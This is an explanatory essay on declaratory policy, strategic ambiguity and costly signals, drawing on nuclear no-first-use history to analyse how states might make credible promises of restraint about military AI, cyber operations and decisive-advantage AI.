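# Declaratory Policy and Strategic Ambiguity in Governing Dangerous AI Capabilities

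## What are declaratory policy and strategic ambiguity?

Declaratory policy is what a state says publicly about when and how it would use, or refrain from using, a capability. A state uses strategic ambiguity when it deliberately leaves rivals unsure about its capabilities, thresholds, responses or intentions. Nuclear-armed governments have used both since the 1940s, and governments now do the same with artificial intelligence.

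In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. A rival's military planner learns what a senior official was willing to say on television, but not which operations count as major, what a person has to do to be involved, or whether either country's armed forces have changed any procedures. Nuclear strategists faced the same gaps decades ago, and most of the terms for them come from that field.

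### Declaratory policy and posture

Andreasen's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* defines nuclear declaratory policy as public statements by leaders and governments about the circumstances in which they might use nuclear weapons. An adversary may ignore these statements and look only at the arsenal, but an ally under American protection pays close attention to them because its survival may depend on them. According to *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use* (Panda and Narang, 2021), Russia and North Korea would doubt an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first, while Japan, which counts on at least the possibility of American first use against a conventional attack, might believe it and feel less protected.

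Posture is the forces, plans, training and procedures a state actually has, which may not match its declaratory policy. Vipin Narang's definition, which appears in CEDA's *Nuclear Posture definitions*, a compilation of evidence for debaters, covers the weapons, the doctrine for using them, and the procedures for managing and releasing them. He focuses on posture because, he argues, states care more about what an adversary can credibly do than about what it says.

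Paul Nitze, who had directed policy planning at the US State Department under President Harry Truman, gave the classic statement of the difference in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1956. He observed that people use the word "policy" in two senses. Action policy is the guidance that would actually steer a government's conduct in a crisis. Declaratory policy is what the government says for its political and psychological effect. A government can have both at once, and the two may differ.

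Nitze was thinking of the doctrine that became known as massive retaliation, which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had announced in January 1954. Under it, even a limited communist attack might bring a devastating American nuclear response. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he thought such a blanket nuclear threat was not credible. When the Korean War began in 1950, the United States had a practical monopoly on deliverable atomic bombs, and Stalin had approved the attack on South Korea anyway. The 1956 article still held that the weapons themselves mattered. It compared them to queens in chess, which may never take a piece but can determine which side is able to advance a pawn safely. Posture can therefore influence a rival even without a declaration.

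*In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994), a history of American nuclear policy, distinguishes declaratory policy from acquisition policy (which weapons a state develops and buys), employment policy (how it targets them and plans their use), and deployment policy (how it stations its forces and how ready it keeps them). These policies can be very inconsistent with one another, as they were under Truman. The US government held open the option of using nuclear weapons first against a major Soviet attack, but until the Korean War a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept custody of the bombs and would release them only on the president's order. Truman also refused to tell military planners how many bombs there were, and several war plans listed far more targets than the country had weapons. A Soviet analyst working only from American statements would have overestimated what the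 United States could do at short notice.

Specialists disagree about how closely a state's declarations should match its forces. Chambers, Milne and colleagues (2021), in *No-First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a study that the US Congress required, treat the two as separate. They argue that the United States could renounce first use without altering any weapon, since it can always choose not to use its weapons first. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Is the Sole Purpose of U.S. Nuclear Weapons?* argues that a declaration brings its benefits only if the president also writes it into plans and force structure. The two positions are compatible, because a state can make a pledge without changing its forces and gain little from it. A rival that wants more than words will look for a costly signal, an act burdensome enough to be less attractive to a state that does not mean what it says.

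### Promises and threats

A state's declarations are either threats to act if provoked, which are meant to deter, or promises of restraint, which are meant to reassure. Either works only as a credible commitment, meaning that others believe the state will carry it out.

The two can conflict, since a promise to one country may remove a threat that protects another. The US government gave this kind of reason for rejecting a no-first-use policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances*, the government held that it might need nuclear options to deter non-nuclear attacks that could cause strategic-level damage to the United States or its allies.

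No first use is a pledge to use a weapon only after an opponent has used it. China has made the pledge without conditions. India's pledge has an exception for major biological or chemical attacks, so Panda and Narang deny that it is a real no-first-use policy. Even an absolute pledge leaves open whether an opponent has "used" a weapon once its missiles are in the air or only when they land.

A sole-purpose declaration sounds similar to a no-first-use pledge but commits a state to less. In it, a state explains why it owns nuclear weapons, typically only to deter nuclear attack. In Panda and Narang's analogy, someone who owns a car for the sole purpose of driving to work may still drive it to the emergency room one night, whereas a no-first-use pledge is a promise never to drive it there.

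Small changes in the wording of a "sole purpose" declaration can greatly change what it permits. Before taking office as president, Joe Biden said that the sole purpose of the US nuclear arsenal should be to deter and, if necessary, retaliate against a nuclear attack. The mention of retaliation brings this version close to no first use. Without it, a president could argue that striking North Korean missiles as their crews prepared to launch them served to deter nuclear attack. A still looser version would extend the purpose to "significant strategic attacks", nuclear or otherwise. The phrase "sole purpose" goes back at least to a 1947 article by Albert Einstein, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that it has no settled definition.

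A negative security assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that do not have them. The five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have all given such assurances, and the UN Security Council took note of them in 1995. The assurances are not legally binding, and most have exceptions. The American, British, French and Russian versions of 1995 do not cover a non-nuclear state that joins a nuclear-armed one in an attack.

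A red line is an act or threshold that a state says will bring a response. States can move their red lines. Russia's 2020 doctrine reserved nuclear retaliation against a conventional attack for cases where the state's existence was in jeopardy. The 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus, which the Arms Control Association reads as a lower threshold. The new threshold is also vaguer, because a government can judge its sovereignty to be under critical threat long before its survival is in doubt.

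### Statements, norms and treaties

A promise can be much more binding in one form than in another. A unilateral statement binds only the government that makes it, and a later government can drop it. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and the Russian defence ministry abandoned the pledge in 1993.

In a joint statement, several governments endorse the same words. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states did so in January 2022, when their leaders affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. A joint statement makes it harder for one party to claim later that it understood the terms differently, though it usually creates no legal duty and no way to verify compliance. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, is closest to this type.

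Political norms are standards of conduct that many states accept without making them law, such as the rules of responsible behaviour in cyberspace that UN members have endorsed. A state that breaks one risks criticism, retaliation and a worse reputation. Treaties create legal obligations. Some, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, also provide for verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment. Others contain no inspections, so a legally binding commitment is not necessarily one that can be checked.

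A promise can in principle move up this scale. China called in 2010 for a binding international agreement against first use, and India said in 2014 that it was ready to turn its pledges into multilateral legal arrangements, but no such treaty exists.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

For more than fifty years, the United States has practised what officials call calculated ambiguity about using nuclear weapons. Panda and Narang give two reasons for it. A vague threat reduces the risk of a commitment trap, in which a government has to carry out a threat because it made one. It also leaves an adversary unsure, at each step of an escalating crisis, whether the next step will bring a nuclear reply. This kind of ambiguity can apply to four different things.

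A state can be ambiguous about what capabilities it has. Israel has never acknowledged its nuclear arsenal, although outside observers have believed since the 1960s that it exists. A government cannot announce rules for using a weapon it does not admit to owning, so Israel has no nuclear declaratory policy. The Arms Control Association, for example, finds no Israeli statement about using nuclear weapons against states without them.

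A state can be ambiguous about its threshold, meaning what would provoke it to respond. Pakistan openly has nuclear weapons but keeps the conditions for their use imprecise because, its officials have said, a clear line would let the Indian military mount provocations just below it. The US threshold is also imprecise. The US government has long said that it would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", and in 2018 the first Trump administration added that these could include significant non-nuclear attacks, among them attacks on civilian infrastructure or on nuclear command and warning systems. The list was explicitly incomplete, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No-First-Use Policy Explained* points out that it could cover a cyberattack.

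Ambiguity about response concerns what a state would do after someone crosses the line. The standard example is Taiwan, where the threshold, a Chinese invasion, is fairly clear, but the United States has for decades avoided a binding commitment to fight. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for selling Taiwan defensive arms and maintaining the American capacity to resist an attack, but it does not commit the United States to using that capacity. Supporters of the policy hope that it deters Beijing from invading and also discourages Taipei from declaring independence in the belief that American help is certain. In 1954, Dulles left the response open in a different way, by promising retaliation "by means and at places of our own choosing".

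The last kind concerns what a state intends. For years Iran enriched uranium far beyond the needs of its civilian reactors while denying that it sought a bomb. International inspectors could weigh the uranium and count the centrifuges, but these measurements could not settle whether Iran's leaders meant to build a weapon, stay within reach of one, or trade the programme away.

Unclear language is not always strategic. At the Munich Security Conference in 2018, the Chinese official Fu Ying promised that China would not use nuclear weapons against "any nuclear state", almost certainly meaning to say "non-nuclear". Negotiators may also choose a vague word because they could not agree on a precise one. Outsiders can struggle to tell deliberate ambiguity from accidental ambiguity, and the word "major" in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding could be either.

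### The AI capabilities at issue

Four uses of AI raise these questions most sharply. One is nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, advise leaders, and authorise and transmit nuclear orders. AI could be used in any of these tasks. A promise that a human will always authorise a launch does not cover software that interprets the radar data that human relies on.

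Autonomous weapons are systems that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Debate about them centres on human control, a requirement that people make specified military decisions, or can effectively decide or stop them. Governments dispute exactly what this requires. Unlike no first use, which concerns an event the whole world could see, the first use of a nuclear weapon, human control concerns how someone reached a decision. A strike with a person in charge may look the same from outside as one without.

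AI-run cyber operations are intrusions in which AI systems do much of the work of finding weaknesses, breaking in and moving through a network. Bessent said in the same interview that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were already playing a part in cyberattacks. Establishing who carried out a cyberattack, known as attribution, is often difficult. States also break into each other's networks in peacetime, so if a state pledged not to do it first, it would be unclear which intrusion counted as the first.

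The remaining category is AI powerful enough to shift the balance of power between states. Such a system need not be a weapon, but it might speed up weapons research, intelligence analysis and economic growth together. Some analysts fear that it could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. A rival that expected this might consider a preventive attack to stop the other state from gaining that advantage. Ambiguity about intention matters most in this case, because the same research programme could serve a government seeking prosperity or one seeking dominance.

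## What makes a promise of restraint believable?

If a government that intends to break a promise of restraint can make it as easily as one that intends to keep it, a rival learns little from hearing it. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk. Trager (2011) observes in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that cheap-talk threats between bitter adversaries sometimes cannot change the other side's beliefs at all. Promises of restraint have the same weakness, because a state planning an attack has good reason to sound peaceful.

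Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be aggressive or restrained, where a restrained state would not attack even if it could gain by doing so. Restrained states make a certain pledge 90% of the time. Aggressive states make it 60% of the time, to put others off their guard. Out of 100 states of each type, 90 restrained and 60 aggressive ones make the pledge, so 90 of the 150 pledging states are restrained. The pledge should therefore raise the rival's belief that the state is restrained from 50% to only 60%.

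Now suppose the pledge comes with an action, such as scrapping bombers, that only 20% of aggressive states are willing to imitate. If 90 restrained states and 20 aggressive ones do this, the rival's belief that a state is restrained rises to 90 out of 110, or about 82%. The restrained states behave as they did before, so the whole increase comes from aggressive states dropping out. This is why, as Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a signal must require a sacrifice from a dishonest sender but need not require one from an honest sender.

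In practice, acts of restraint often disadvantage the honest sender too. Scrapping bombers leaves a peaceful state more exposed, and if only 40% of restrained states take that risk, the rival's belief in the state's restraint rises to just 67%. The result also depends on what the rival believed beforehand. A rival that initially sees a 10% chance of restraint would reach only 33% even after the more persuasive version of the act.

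Governments can sometimes influence each other with words alone. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) describes a private German warning to Russia that Germany could not guarantee its neutrality in a conflict that threatened Austria. Germany had spent nothing and staked no reputation before a domestic audience, yet Chancellor Otto von Bismarck thought the warning had created a "new situation" between the two countries. Russia had some reason to believe the warning, since Germany risked losing Russian goodwill by sending it. A government risks much less by making an insincere promise of restraint, because the listener hopes to hear such a promise.

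### The cost of breaking a promise

A rival can rely on a state's promise, even if it doubts that the state is peaceful by nature, as long as the state would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise when tempted. Suppose a state promises not to seize an island worth 10 units to it, and the sanctions for seizing it would do 15 units of harm. Even an aggressive government would keep that promise. If prospectors then find oil and the island becomes worth 30, the same sanctions would no longer be enough to deter the state.

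A state can make its promise more believable by revealing what it wants or by changing what it would gain or lose, and costly signals can do both.

### Four kinds of costly signal

The political scientist James Fearon set out two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders tie their hands when they create a cost that they will bear later if they fail to follow through. The usual example is an audience cost, the political or reputational damage a leader suffers for going back on a public statement. Leaders sink costs when they spend something at the outset that they cannot get back, whatever happens next.

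Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the final cost depends on the state keeping its word. Combining these differences gives four kinds, and Quek named the two new ones installment costs and reducible costs.

An American nuclear base on an ally's territory illustrates two of the four kinds of costly signal. The money spent building it is a sunk cost. Running it is an installment cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for a base with 20 warheads, in addition to the continuing risk of an accident. Fearon's example of tied hands was President Bill Clinton's military build-up before the American intervention in Haiti in 1994. The build-up was so large and public that backing down would have been humiliating.

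A reducible cost is one that a state has already incurred but can offset by following through. When President John F. Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also said that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at the Guantanamo naval base. The evacuation was a burden if peace held, but it would reduce the harm from a war. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Nikita Khrushchev received that report shortly before he wrote to Kennedy to propose a settlement.

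Most real signals combine sunk costs with tied hands. Mobilising troops costs money whether or not there is a war, but *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) points out that it also ties a leader's hands by improving the odds of winning one.

These examples are all threats, but the same four kinds of signal can support a promise of restraint. A state that promised not to build long-range missiles could demolish its test site (a sunk cost) or pay every year to host foreign inspectors (an installment cost). It could tie its hands by signing a treaty that imposed trade penalties for a breach. It could also convert its missile factory to make airliners, an expense it would recover only by staying out of the missile business. Hosting inspectors is the least secure of these commitments, because the state can send them home. Quek therefore expects rivals to discount installment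 costs unless something else compels the state to keep paying.

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. They read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory. Each participant learned of one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

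| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of following through | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the time of the signal | None | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | Later | None | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | Later | The state avoids the cost | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | At the time of the signal | The state recovers the cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

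Except for reducible costs, a signal with a small cost was no more convincing than one with no cost. People may take a small cost as evidence that the sender was unwilling to bear a larger one. Even high installment costs were not clearly more convincing than no cost.

Participants in the experiment were told exactly what each signal cost, whereas a foreign intelligence service has to guess. The experiment also left out the countries' histories. It tested only threats, and the four kinds of signal could rank differently for promises.

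### When power shifts

Even a sincere promise can fail if the balance of power is about to change. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell starts from the premise that war destroys things, so there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting. States may fail to agree on it because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve. But they may also fail when they know everything about each other, because neither can bind itself to honour the deal later. Powell calls this a commitment problem.

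Suppose that states A and B are dividing territory worth 100. A war would destroy 20, and the winner would take the remaining 80. A has a 40% chance of winning today but will have a 70% chance next year.

B can expect 48 from fighting now (60% of 80). Next year A could expect 56 from a war (70% of 80), so it would accept no less than 56 in any deal, which would leave B with at most 44. A could offer today to split the territory evenly and permanently, which would give B 50 instead of the 48 it expects from fighting now, and A 50 instead of 32. But next year A would gain 6 by breaking the deal, and B can foresee this, so it attacks today.

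Neither state has lied or misunderstood anything, but even if A's offer is sincere, B has to consider what A will want a year from now. If A's chance of winning rose only to 60%, A could demand no more than 48 next year, B would keep at least 52, and B would do better to wait. (The example ignores what B earns in the meantime, which matters little if both states care mostly about the long run.) In Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. A penalty of more than 6 for breaking the deal would also have kept the peace, provided that A could not escape it once it was stronger.

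The same thing can happen between states growing at the same rate if striking first gives a large advantage. A state that negotiates passes its chance to strike first to its opponent, and this shifts power toward the opponent. With the losses in the example, patient states could not trust each other's promises not to attack if striking first rather than second raised the chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

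Yoder points out that as a state grows stronger, its threats become more believable because it will be more willing to fight, but its promises become less believable because even an aggressive state would behave well while others could still stop it. A rival may also be unable to tell what good behaviour shows, since a state that cooperates on trade may care little about trade and a great deal about a disputed border. Yoder concludes that reassuring a rival is generally harder than threatening one.

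### Do leaders pay for breaking their word?

A public declaration binds a leader only if someone punishes the leader for abandoning it. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters do, using experiments inside opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour and a US president who either stayed out or threatened to use force and then backed down. Approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat, and 72% of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president's saying one thing and doing another. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

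A penalty of 16 points may still not be enough to hold a leader to a threat. Trager and Vavreck (2011) object in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare this penalty with the political cost of going to war. A president who would lose more support by fighting than by backing down still has a reason to back down.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including the Suez crisis, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched earlier statements, and they worried about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. The authoritarian governments that were threatened did not seem to reason about democratic politics as audience-cost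 theory assumes. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

The historical record is also incomplete, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down avoid making threats they may have to abandon, so those penalties never appear in it. The surveys and the case histories are compatible if voters would punish a clear breach but leaders seldom commit themselves clearly enough to be caught in one. Reiter (2025) goes further in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, arguing that states avoid binding commitments to fight because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. A government might avoid binding promises of restraint for a similar reason, fearing that it would later need the option it had given up.

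Nearly all of this research concerns threats. *Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) also tested promises, with 2,226 American respondents recruited online. The study used Tomz's scenario but added a president who promised to stay out of the conflict and then sent troops. Of the respondents who read that version, 41% approved, compared with 53% when the president had threatened force from the start and followed through. Breaking a promise of restraint thus lowered approval by 12 points. Making an empty threat lowered it by 22 points: 29% approved, compared with 51% when the president promised to stay out and did.

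The 12-point penalty almost vanished when the president cited new information and the agreement of military experts. Approval rose to 51%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 53% for the consistent president. This seriously weakens the penalty as a deterrent in practice, because a government that breaks a promise of restraint can nearly always point to something new. Levy and colleagues also suspect that many respondents took "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", so breaking a more explicit promise might have reduced approval further.

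The promise in the experiment also concerned another country's war, and a pledge of restraint towards a rival may have even less support at home. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries about AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

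### Costly signals for AI

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's four kinds of signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their examples of tying hands include national policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test AI models. They count licensing rules for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Installment costs would come from long-running verification or from tracking how data centres use AI chips. Their reducible costs include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings are easier to understand.

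They offered these as ways for governments and companies to reduce the danger that rivals misread each other. They acknowledged that openness can conflict with privacy and security, and that companies, which lead much of AI development, may weigh costs differently from governments. They recommended trying out signals in tabletop exercises and in talks with both allies and competitors.

Some of their examples look weak because an aggressive state would imitate them. Testing facilities and interpretable models are useful to any government that wants its weapons to work, so a rival learns little about intentions from spending on them. Accounting for chips is more promising, provided the rival can see the accounts, because a state with a secret programme would have more to lose by sharing them.

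Daniels returned to the theme that December in *Costly signaling* (2023), a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that stressed the need for clear signals in AI policy and discussed President Joe Biden's new executive order on AI. President Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. A rival that had treated the order as evidence of American intentions would have had to reassess those intentions.

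Patell and Guest adopt the same four categories but are less hopeful about them where one state might gain overwhelming power through AI. An aggressive government might accept almost any ordinary cost while it waited to gain that power. They think costs that change a government's incentives are more likely to work than costs that only reveal its intentions, although the necessary penalties may be too large to be politically feasible. They also propose "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for a state to break its promise even if it later wanted to.

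## Have nuclear no-first-use pledges been believed?

China, the Soviet Union and India have all promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and their rivals have mostly not believed them. *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Narang and Michelini, 2024) compared how adversaries received the three pledges and found that they trusted a pledge only when they already had fairly good relations with the state that made it, or when that state had no means of using nuclear weapons first against them. These conditions rarely hold. A government seldom needs reassurance from a friend, and a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons can usually also fire them first.

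### The wording of the pledges

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China declared that it would never use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances" (Chinese Government, 1964). It has not formally revised the pledge since.

Leonid Brezhnev's pledge of June 1982 was almost as absolute, and it took effect as soon as Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko announced it at the United Nations. But Brezhnev added that Soviet policy would take account of whether the other nuclear powers made the same pledge. Matthew Costlow, who opposes an American pledge, argues in the National Institute for Public Policy's *A Net Assessment of Nuclear Policies* (2021) that this was a near-explicit threat to reconsider.

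Soon after its 1998 nuclear tests, India pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. According to CNDP India's *India and the policy of no first use of nuclear weapons*, India wrote the pledge into a formal doctrine in January 2003, with an exception for biological and chemical attacks.

Many analysts found China's no-first-use pledge more credible than the Soviet Union's because the two countries' forces differed. The wording of the pledges was too similar to explain the difference in credibility.

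### What the Warsaw Pact archives showed

American officials dismissed the Soviet pledge from the start. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress that Moscow had also promised to stop deploying SS-20s, three-warhead missiles that could reach Western Europe, and had then deployed 50 more. Fritz Ermarth, the US intelligence community's senior officer for the Soviet Union, thought the pledge did reveal that the Soviet Union, which had larger conventional forces in Europe, would rather win a war there without nuclear weapons. But he still expected Moscow to strike first if NATO's nuclear threats began to look dangerous.

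Records that became public after the Cold War support Ermarth's view. Boll's *By Blood, Not Ballots* (1994) describes plans from East German army files for an attack on West Germany. Between 78 and 90 tactical nuclear weapons, with yields of 3 to 100 kilotons, were available to support East German troops, and planners had already chosen the targets. (The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.) According to the National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005), a collection of 193 Warsaw Pact documents also includes plans to use nuclear weapons first, ostensibly to pre-empt a Western strike.

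The two documents that the archive cites for early nuclear use date from 1977 and 1978, before the pledge, so they cannot show that Moscow broke its word. The exercises that Boll describes are better evidence. In 1989, seven years after the pledge, Pact officers simulated the use of 76 nuclear weapons against Schleswig-Holstein in northern West Germany, and Soviet and East German forces rehearsed another nuclear attack in June 1990. In a real alert during a NATO exercise in November 1983, Soviet commanders ordered squadrons in East Germany and Poland to arm their aircraft with nuclear bombs and kept them on 30-minute alert, according to The War Zone's *Misinterpretation of 1983 NATO exercise led to the Soviets arming 100 jets*.

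Soviet planners could reconcile all this with the pledge. In many of their scenarios, NATO attacked, began to lose and prepared to use nuclear weapons, and the Pact fired just before NATO could. They used the term "meeting strike" for an exchange in which both sides fired almost simultaneously. If they had misread NATO's preparations, the Soviet Union would have started a nuclear war while believing it was responding to one.

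The pledge may have influenced the armed forces. A Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, said in 1987 that the army had removed every mention of a first nuclear strike from its manuals. Boll notes that Pact exercises in the mid-1980s seemed to leave out nuclear operations, though these were prominent again by 1988. He found no record of how Soviet leaders would have authorised a strike. The archives therefore show that the armed forces kept and rehearsed the option of first use, but not that the leadership would have taken it.

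When Russia dropped its no-first-use pledge in 1993, the Clinton administration advised its spokespeople to say that the United States and its allies had never taken it seriously.

### India's pledge and Pakistan's doubts

India has less need to use nuclear weapons first because its conventional forces are stronger than Pakistan's. It also traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, but it has since put nuclear missiles on submarines and in sealed canisters, which probably means keeping some warheads and missiles together. The pledge's exception for chemical and biological attacks raises further doubt, because India itself would judge whether such an attack had happened and who was responsible.

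In a 2016 book, Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian national security adviser, defended India's no-first-use pledge but described a grey area over when India might strike first at another nuclear-armed state. According to the Stimson Center, some champions of Pakistan's nuclear force thought reports of his views confirmed their worst suspicions. The military body that manages Pakistan's arsenal was already improving Pakistan's ability to hit India's nuclear forces. In 2019 the Indian defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said India had kept strictly to no first use but future policy would depend on circumstances.

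Indian officials are just as sceptical of China. The National Institute for Public Policy notes that many of them doubt China's no-first-use pledge, although it is more absolute than India's.

### China's changing arsenal

For decades, China's nuclear forces were consistent with its no-first-use pledge. In 2002, the US government believed China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, which had thousands of warheads to retaliate with. China also stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so it would have needed time to prepare an attack. American officials still had doubts, partly because Chinese strategists discussed possible exceptions, including conventional strikes on China's nuclear forces, American intervention over Taiwan, and a threat to Chinese territory.

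China's arsenal has since grown quickly. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has added 350 silos, or underground launchers, and that the Pentagon believes about 100 of them now hold missiles. In December 2024 China test-launched several long-range missiles in quick succession, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could fire many silo-based missiles rapidly.

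The Pentagon also thinks that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch after detecting incoming missiles but before they landed. Gural notes in *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition* that Chinese officials disagree about whether this would violate the no-first-use pledge. If the warning were false, China would unintentionally use nuclear weapons first.

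The new silos do not by themselves contradict the pledge. A country that promises not to strike first needs weapons that will survive a first strike, and an attacker that aimed two warheads at each new silo would need 700 warheads. China also could not disarm the United States, because the highest American projection, 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, is less than half of the current US stockpile. A limited first strike would be more feasible. The Pentagon thinks China is probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, which would suit its accurate regional missiles.

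Kristensen and colleagues judge that China still stores nearly all its warheads away from their launchers, which is the best remaining evidence for China's no-first-use pledge. They add that Xi Jinping has purged leaders of the missile force and seems unlikely to give it warheads in normal times. But the force now practises for higher readiness. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the force conducts high-alert duties every month and rotates units to ready-to-launch status.

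### What outsiders can check

Inspections cannot verify a no-first-use pledge because it concerns a decision that leaders have not yet made. Even a leader who intended to keep the pledge might break it while losing a war.

Access to an adversary's secret plans may not settle the question either. Warsaw Pact spies had extensive access to NATO plans that the National Security Archive calls unequivocally defensive, yet Soviet planners, who took Western hostility for granted, misread them. Some of their allies' intelligence officers understood that the plans were defensive. The preface to the East German Ministry of State Security's *US and NATO Military Planning on Mission of V Corps/US Army* (1982), which covers a stolen American war plan, describes NATO's concept as defensive.

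Outsiders can observe parts of a posture, however. Commercial satellites photograph silos, airfields and submarine bases, and missile tests are hard to hide. It is harder to tell whether a silo holds a missile, and harder still to tell whether the missile carries a warhead. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Past estimates have been badly wrong. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, when the Pentagon announced a figure less than half that size.

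Inspectors can see more if the host government lets them in. New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. In some of these, inspectors counted the warheads on a chosen missile. Similar visits could confirm that a state's missiles had no warheads on them. The state might still strike first, but not within minutes, and a rival might notice it moving the warheads.

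### China's proposed treaty

China's State Council Information Office presents the country's no-first-use pledge itself as the most practical form of transparency in its November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The paper mentions improvements in early warning and "rapid response" but gives no warhead numbers and does not explain the country's new missile silos.

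China first sent the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states a draft no-first-use treaty in 1994. That year it also exchanged no-first-use pledges with Russia, which had just given up its general pledge. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the latest draft in *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024). The five states would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another, but any of them could withdraw if "extraordinary events" jeopardised its supreme interests. Arms control treaties often have such a clause, but a war desperate enough to tempt a government into using nuclear weapons would almost certainly count as such an event. The draft has no provision for verification.

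Salisbury CND's *The NPT* reports that in May 2024 an American official asked of China's no-first-use proposal, "how sincere are they?" Shen (2026), China's disarmament ambassador, said in *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment* that if the United States doubted the commitment's credibility, the nuclear-weapon states could negotiate a legally binding one. This would make a breach illegal, but American doubts concern what China would do in a war it was losing, when illegality might matter little.

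The Chinese scholar Li Bin makes the more promising suggestion of writing confidence-building measures into the treaty. Diplomats at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty considered something similar. Salisbury CND's *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026) quotes a May draft that called on nuclear-weapon states to renounce first use and adapt their doctrine and forces accordingly.

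Alberque (2025) objects that China's treaty would not cover the nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as India and Pakistan. He also argues that it would weaken deterrence of non-nuclear attacks, which is the main concern of America's allies.

### The debate over an American pledge

The United States adopted a policy of first use "if necessary" after the Berlin crisis of 1948, to offset what it saw as Soviet conventional superiority in Europe. Holdren argues in *The overwhelming case for no first use* (2020) that it should now renounce first use whether or not other countries do. Supporters of a pledge doubt that anyone believes an American threat to start a nuclear war with a country that can retaliate. They argue that building forces to make the threat believable encourages rivals to expand their own. A rival that feared an American first strike might also fire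 its weapons early in a crisis to avoid losing them.

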